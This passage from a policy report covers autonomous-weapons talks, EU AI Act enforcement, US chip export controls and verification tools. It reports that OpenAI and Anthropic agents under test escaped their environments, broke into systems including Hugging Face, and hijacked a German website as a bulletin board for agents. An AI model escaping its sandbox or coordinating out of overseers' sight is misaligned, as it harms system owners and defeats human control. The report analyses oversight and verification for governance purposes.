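States disagree about what belongs in the first tier. The narrowest version would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That adds little, since the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had already reaffirmed that states must not use such weapons. China proposed a similarly narrow category in 2022. It covered only weapons with several features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch, so it would have excluded any weapon with a working off switch. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would change much more,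 because it would cover a machine that reliably attacked only enemy soldiers, which existing law might allow.

### Is existing law enough?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. In September, Russia argued that this law fully covers weapons that use AI and that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. India warned against stigmatising a technology and obstructing legitimate research, and said that states face different security conditions. The United States wants the experts to explain how the existing rules apply and wants states to share information voluntarily about how they follow them.

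The ICRC replies in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know where an attack will happen can't weigh the likely civilian harm against the military advantage. The UN human rights office also doubts that machines can make such assessments, and asks who would answer for their mistakes.

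This reply is convincing for the munition searching a city, but much less so for a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, which navies have used for decades. That difference favours regulating by circumstances of use over a general ban. Russia's claim about precision may also be right for particular weapons. A machine that recognises a tank better than an exhausted conscript could save lives. But somebody has to test whether it does, and France listed the technical details of testing among the matters the experts had left unsettled. Specific rules can also be useful where general law already applies, which is why states wrote protocols on mines and blinding lasers although the general law covered both.

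### How one state can block a text

Under a consensus rule, a conference adopts a text only if no party formally objects, so one party can block a text that 127 others approve. Negotiators therefore delete whatever a determined state dislikes long before anyone formally objects. Belgium warned in March 2026 against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks.

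In return, consensus keeps the major military powers involved. Russia, the United States, China and India all accepted the September text. Even South Africa, which wants a mandate to negotiate, cautioned against moving the subject to another forum.

Panama raised one way around the consensus rule that would stay within the convention. Article 8 allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. By August 2026, 66 of the 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is one more than a majority requires. Some of them may be unwilling to defy Washington and Moscow, though, and such a conference might still choose to decide by consensus.

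States could also finish the negotiations in the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia never signed the treaty, and the United States signed but didn't ratify it.

The third route is a separate conference of willing states. After the parties to the 1980 convention agreed only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere. They adopted the treaty less than a year later, and it has been in force since 1999. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Even so, the United States used almost no antipersonnel mines in the two decades that followed, which suggests that a treaty can influence a state that rejects it. That influence has limits, however, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania,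 Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence on outsiders, because it is much harder to establish whether a person approved a drone strike than to recognise a landmine or the injury it causes.

### A drone with two modes

A small drone might carry a camera, an explosive charge and a chip that recognises vehicles. In supervised mode it finds a target, sends a picture to its operator and waits for approval, while in autonomous mode it attacks without waiting. An army can switch modes with a software update, or perhaps by changing one setting.

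An inspector who opened the drone would see the same camera, chip and explosive whether it was in autonomous or operator-controlled mode. At best, the inspector could rule out autonomy in drones without a chip capable of recognising targets. Armies have good reason to add such chips, because an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator.

The inspector would learn more by reading the software. The inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version and check stored drones against it later, but the army could install another version the day after the visit. The army would probably also refuse to show the code, since an enemy who knew how the drone recognised vehicles could learn to fool it. Flying the drone on a test range with the radio link cut would show only how that version behaved that day.

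A treaty could instead require a physical lock that prevents the charge from exploding without a coded message from the operator's handset. Inspectors could examine the lock's circuit, but they could not tell from it whether a person or another computer had sent the message. Armies whose drones faced jamming would also resist the requirement, because jamming could block the message.

Records kept after each attack have a similar weakness. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each proposal. The log would show a human approval for every strike, although the operator could hardly have examined any of the targets. A News notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in particular attacks, and this example suggests that even private records might not.

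The wording of the rules affects how easily inspectors can check compliance. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, covered weapons that "can" identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Read literally, that includes the drone in both modes, and an inspector could at least look for the capability. It would also bring many ordinary drones under the rules. A requirement that applies only while the drone is in autonomous mode would be narrower, but inspectors couldn't check it.

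It is also unclear whether the switch would trigger a legal review. Many states must review the legality of a new weapon before adopting it, but they haven't agreed whether a modified weapon needs another review. In September, the United States and France both listed the review of modified systems among the unresolved questions.

Some bans work without inspectors. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers provides for none, and no army has openly fielded such weapons. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, while a drone that keeps working when its radio fails offers an obvious military advantage.

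### What this record means for civilian AI treaties

The expert meetings began in 2014, and their present mandate runs to 2028. If talks on advanced AI opened in 2027 and moved at the same pace, they would reach this point in 2041, still without a decision on whether the rules should be binding. An agreement between the United States and China, as in Plan A, could be faster because only two governments would have to accept it.

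The experts did not agree on what an autonomous weapon is until 2026. This delay supports the decision of treaty drafters such as MIRI's to start with quantities like FLOP and chips. It also supports the warning by Shih and colleagues that no one can yet check the claim that "AI stays under human control". A treaty that relied on the phrase might win wide support because each government could interpret it differently.

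Advanced AI is easier to inspect than autonomous weapons. Small workshops in dozens of countries can build drones, but training a leading AI model currently takes a large data centre that is difficult to hide. States may also have more reason to restrain themselves with AI, because losing control of a superintelligence would endanger their own country, while a poorly controlled drone mostly endangers other people. This only applies if the government believes in the danger, and President Trump has dismissed it.

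On the other hand, the landmine treaty is a poor model for advanced AI. Each state that gave up its mines made some land safer, even though Russia kept its own. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would bring little such partial benefit.

The two-mode problem also applies to AI models after deployment. A company can set an AI agent to ask a person before it sends money or changes a computer system, and can remove that step with a similar software change. Limits on training compute don't affect this setting, and laws that require human oversight of civilian systems, such as the EU's AI Act, have to address it directly. Unlike arms inspectors, civilian regulators can demand a company's records and fine it for refusing.

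## The EU AI Act and developers based outside Europe

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to govern advanced AI through a civilian regulator. It binds companies in all 27 member states directly, without the ratifications that have delayed the Council of Europe's convention. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and since the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had to work out how far the law applies to them.

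### Two sets of duties

One set of duties covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use, such as sorting job applicants, assessing credit or helping the police. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. If a bank in Madrid bought an American system that scores loan applicants, the American provider would have to build in a way to overrule the scores, and the bank would have to assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

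None of this applies yet, because an amending law postponed the main high-risk rules six days before they were due to take effect in August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lifland and colleagues think AI may beat top experts at virtually everything by 2028, which begins four weeks after the first of these dates.

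The other set concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents, but they don't need the Commission's permission to train such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training.

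These duties, unlike Article 14, were in force when the agents escaped. Article 14 would not have covered the incidents anyway, because it applies to high-risk uses such as sorting job applicants or scoring loans, and testing a model's hacking ability is not one of them.

### How the Act reaches a Californian company

The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. For AI systems, meaning finished products built around a model, it also covers foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU. It would cover a California firm that used an AI system on its own servers to rank job applicants and emailed the list to an employer in Milan.

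Foreign providers must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes, so that the authorities have someone to contact. The same principle already applies to imported toys and cars, whose manufacturers have to meet European rules only for the products they sell in Europe.

### The Commission's powers and the size of a fine

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can:

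- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model, with the help of independent experts, and require the provider to give access to it;
- request measures to comply with the law or reduce a risk, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the provider then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.

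The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, give incomplete or misleading information, ignore a requested measure, or refuse access to a model. A provider can respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the €15 million limit applies. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

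The maximum is based on sales in the previous financial year, which helps fast-growing companies. If the larger company's sales had tripled to €60 billion by the time of the decision, the maximum would still be €600 million, or less than four days' sales.

### The agents that left their test environments

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Two models under test had generated more than 700 agents that acted together, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins at the end of the month. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes them to a testing partner's configuration error, which gave the Claude models real internet access.

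Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A third case had a clearer European connection. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* described how OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents.

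In its first formal step, in late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

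On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies a second, narrower set of questions, about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. They replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December, or in January if the decision slipped. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still its position on 6 December.

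More than four months after the disclosures, the Commission had opened no formal case and fined nobody. That is a long time in AI development but short compared with the Commission's competition cases, which often take years.

### The research exemption

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. The law firm Freshfields points out that the exemption does not cover real-world testing. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model still being tested, which would put both companies' summer incidents outside the Commission's authority.

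A Commission official gave a different reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is intuitive but hard to find in the Act's text. The exemption depends on what the provider was doing, and a company whose model escapes has neither put it on sale nor planned a real-world test.

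Bloomberg's sources described a more promising argument, that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument is supported by the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show compliance, which both companies have signed. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, by Pistillo (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the Code asks providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release.

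The AI Office has asked which models escaped, and the answer could decide whether it has a case. If a model was already on sale in Europe, the exemption for testing before release would not help its provider. If the company released it later, the Commission could argue that the company's duties covered the model's whole development. If the company never released it, the case would be much weaker.

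The companies could also object to a fine because the German incident and both summer disclosures came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose one, though the underlying duties had applied for a year by then. A fine for an incomplete answer to the November questions would be easier to defend, because misleading the regulator is a separate offence.

### Models used only inside the company

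The exemption matters even more for a model that a company never sells but uses to design its next model. The Council of Europe's convention would also be hard to apply in this case.

Pistillo sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to AI that companies use internally. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use in the Union", so an internal coding agent available to staff in a European office could qualify. It might also qualify if American staff ran the system and sent its results to European colleagues. However, the duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. The Act's definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before then, and its preamble generally exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes.

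Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a model on its own. They build it into a system with tools and permissions, and putting that system into service may count as placing the model on the market. He concludes that the Act covers internal use unless the company developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research, though he treats the question as open. A company that used a model only to improve other models would probably claim the research exception.

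Even his broad reading of the Act requires some connection with Europe. If only staff in San Francisco used the model, and its output stayed there, the Act would probably not apply until the company sold a successor to Europeans. California is better placed to regulate such internal use because its Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally.

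### Evidence and money abroad

The Commission can interview company staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026), but it can't search an office in San Francisco or force an engineer there to testify. It depends largely on the records companies choose to keep. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

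The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that nobody had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA had received, and Anthropic makes a version with different safeguards. Tests on a restricted version would reveal little about the version the company's own researchers use.

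Fines are easy to collect from a company with European subsidiaries and customers, and much harder otherwise. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, tens of millions of euros in total. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and was not subject to EU rules. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce foreign penalties.

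A company can also withhold its products from Europe. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from European users and blamed regulatory uncertainty. The Commission's harshest measure, removing a model from the market, has the same effect. Europeans lose access to the model, but its developer can keep training and testing it elsewhere, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can still attack a server in Germany.

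Virkkunen has said that Europeans must have access to models with strong hacking abilities, partly because defenders need them (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The Commission would therefore undermine this goal if it carried out a threat to ban such models.

The American government may make enforcement harder for the EU. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expected formal investigations to raise tensions. But the accusation is harder to sustain in this case because American authorities are also investigating AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks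 to consumers* (2026). Virkkunen said several US states were also investigating.

### Why companies have mostly cooperated

The EU's 450 million people are too valuable a market for most developers to give up. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and new ways for users to object. The EU as a whole has more leverage over foreign developers than a single member country does.

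Developers also have less to lose by cooperating than by entering a dispute. According to the European Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, and the Commission says it still prefers to start with technical dialogue. It must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The August requests went to more than 30 companies, so no developer could complain that it alone had to disclose information.

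The change in access to Anthropic's models is the best evidence that formal powers matter. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Anthropic turned down a meeting with European lawmakers and ENISA about an earlier Mythos model in spring 2026 because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission said it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered ENISA access before August, so the law may have hastened the change without causing it.

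This cooperation has mostly involved sharing information. The Commission has not yet ordered a company to withhold a profitable model. Such an order would be a much harder test of compliance.

### Whether human overseers catch errors

Even a fully enforced Article 14 would protect people only if overseers noticed mistakes. The Commission's research centre tested human oversight with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender and others from one designed to be fair. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) found that participants were equally likely to follow either system. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers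 concluded that overseers need guidance on when to overrule the AI.

Training may not solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using AI critically. Each doctor then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others.

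If the two groups did equally well on the cases without planted errors, the misled doctors scored about 62% on the three with planted errors, a drop of 23 points. They still got a good deal right, so their oversight had some value. But the trial was small, and the doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, far more time than most people who supervise AI systems at work will have.

Supervising agents is harder still. Like the operator with 20 drones, a person who had to approve every action of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face incident would have had almost no time to examine each request. A company can hire more overseers or use other AI systems to filter the requests, but a person who relies on a filter is overseeing the filter. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy, and regulators will have to decide what that means for hundreds of agents at once.

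## US chip export controls and computing rented across borders

The United States can pressure almost anyone who trains large models because American companies design most of the chips, whereas the EU can pressure foreign developers because they want European customers. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep the most powerful chips out of China. It imposed these controls alone, but they are the closest existing thing to a cross-border regime for compute. Buyers have spent four years finding ways around them.

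### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Sellers need a BIS licence to ship listed chips to China, or to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Data-centre chips rated 4,800 or higher are on the list. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is roughly 15,800.

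The 2022 US export controls covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were basically the same as the banned A100 and H100 except for slower data links and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). BIS extended the controls to both chips in 2023 by dropping the data-link test. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before BIS required a licence for that too, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI. Negotiators who define a treaty limit by chip specifications should expect designers to respond the same way.

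TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so many never enter the United States. American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a covered chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, quote the official principle that "the law follows the goods". A Malaysian firm that sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese buyer without a licence therefore breaks American law. BIS can fine the firm, and the Justice Department can seek an extradition, but tracing the chip may require company records that only Malaysia's government can demand.

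### Renting what a company cannot import

In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives only the results of a calculation, not a chip, software or technology. So a Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could rent one in a neighbouring country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. In May 2025 BIS only called it a "red flag" when foreign data centres trained models for Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

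The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence from:

- anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre knowing that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran;
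- a data-centre operator that begins such a service later, with chips it already has;
- an operator that was already providing one, which has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get the licence;
- anyone who sends these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has American headquarters and the seller reports the sales every month.

A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries that need licences, with an exception for preapproved companies.

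Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s. On the assumptions behind MIRI's draft agreement, a cluster of that size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the draft bans training, in about 15 days. It would reach 10²⁵ in five months and 10²⁶ in more than four years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence to train a serious model, though not one at the frontier. They might rent from several unconnected operators to stay under the threshold, but BIS adds together data centres that share workloads, so using them all for one training run would probably put the total over it.

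Sellers are responsible for most of the checking. A company that supplies servers to a data centre in Jakarta has to obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The rule exempts computing used only for product or content recommendations. By its terms, it also excludes data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

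The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and that Congress has not passed it. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already applied wherever a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power, and urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

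### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimated the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch discounts this figure for allegations that may be wrong and scales it up for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China.

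The biggest unknown is what share of smuggled chips investigators detect. Epoch's 90% range is 10% to 80%. Before any discount, 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators detect 80%, and three million if they detect 10%.

| Source | Period | Estimate | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | Dealers multiplied by volume |
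| Zakaria, ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | Grunewald and Fist's figure, projected forward |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Alleged diversions blended with dealer volumes |

These estimates agree partly because they share a method. Epoch modelled its dealer estimate on that of Grunewald and Fist, whose figure Zakaria also built on directly. Trade statistics are a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest prosecution so far, the gap of roughly $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

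That prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three men affiliated with Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that they sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that had no room for them, and that brokers sent most of the machines on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly arrived in April and May 2025 alone. To deceive inspectors, the men allegedly filled the site with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment runs and check the credentials of whoever shows them around.

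According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that authenticate over mobile networks, investigators usually reconstruct schemes to evade export controls from shipping and payment records months or years later. Plan A's estimate that two governments could trace 98.5% of chips has to hold even for chips with forged paperwork.

### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Compute is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to AI chips. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

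The controls also send customers to Huawei. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 for controls that led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. According to the article, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei can gain sales while China still lacks computing power, because Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind.

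It is harder to say how much the scarcity has held back Chinese models. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had developed its model on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If so, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what a company could do under effective controls.

The US government has also loosened the controls itself. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, with 25% going to the US government. By May 2026 BIS had approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional records reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). These chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. But if they had all been H200s and had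 all arrived, legal sales would have exceeded Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

### The chip bills in December 2026

Congress wants to make such reversals harder. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the final text, but they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

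The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also restricts remote access, which could give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The version a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January let Congress block individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

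The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the administration would then impose controls on foreign manufacturers such as ASML.

### Tools for finding chips and customers

Export controls assume that somebody can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop equivalent access through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Avellar and Grunewald rated the tools that governments could introduce within about a year:

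| Tool | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Novel | High | Blind until a data centre connects the chip |
| Random return of chips | Novel | High | Embassies need storage and trained staff |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Remote cameras | Relatively established | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Stronger customer checks | Established | Medium | Cannot monitor customers after the sale |
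| Audits of rented capacity | Novel | Medium | Intrusive for cloud providers |

The location check, which Plan A would also use, has a trusted server time a chip's signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. Smugglers can't make signals travel faster than light, but the servers must allow for ordinary internet delays, so a fast private line could make a distant chip seem closer. Smugglers could also take over a server.

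Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection became weaker on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its chips for US government audits. However, smugglers who already have chips have no reason to install an update, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking existing chips closely now.

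BIS could check for diverted chips without new hardware by picking serial numbers at random from a register and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If an owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, requesting 22 would give a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000. If the remaining 50,000 or so were missing, requesting five chips would give about the same chance.

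Location checks can't show who is renting a chip that stays in its approved location. To find out, cloud providers have to identify their customers, much as banks do. Exporters now mostly collect documents. A stronger check searches company filings for hidden Chinese owners, but it can miss a front company with a clean record, and a legitimate customer may still pass its models on to a Chinese company. Audits of how much capacity each customer uses would catch some of these cases, but providers would have to give outsiders access to their records.

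Cameras could monitor the racks, as they do at nuclear sites, and auditors could make unexpected requests so that nobody could substitute a recording. BIS's budget is too small and its technology too outdated for it to do much of this itself, so Avellar and Grunewald would rely on exporters and accredited private auditors. Host governments could also help. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

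### Controls on a rival and limits that both accept

Selling export-controlled Nvidia chips is legal inside China. Dealers advertise them online, and reporters have been able to contact them. If Beijing accepted a treaty, Chinese police could shut those dealers down. Beijing has also shown that it can restrict imports. After Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China imposed its own, and sales did not resume. The smuggling estimates therefore probably overstate how many chips private smugglers would move under a treaty.

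Export controls don't show how a government would cheat on a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it concentrated on inspecting declared facilities. A government could likewise follow the rules at its registered data centres and secretly build another elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test the tools that a treaty would need, which is sensible for the hardware but can't test how a state would behave.

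The controls also place no requirements on American developers, and the US government learns where the chips are without giving China any information in return. If an American company ran the location servers under a treaty, the United States could disable Chinese data centres by having the servers stop responding to their chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests hiding each chip's identity from the servers, or having chips trust servers run by several states, so that no single government could shut the chips down. China would still need a way to check data centres in the United States.

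The American analysts Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, call for both technology that lets "mutually distrustful parties" verify agreements and a longer American lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. A larger lead might make Beijing more willing to negotiate. But the export controls that extend the lead also push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, whose chips American location servers can't track. A treaty could cover those chips only if China agreed to install the checks itself.

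## AI agents built to obey treaties

Chip controls can limit how much computing power a government has, but not what its officials tell their AI systems to do with it. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that states use AI agents designed to refuse any order that would breach a particular treaty. These agents would carry out long tasks on their own and normally obey officials.

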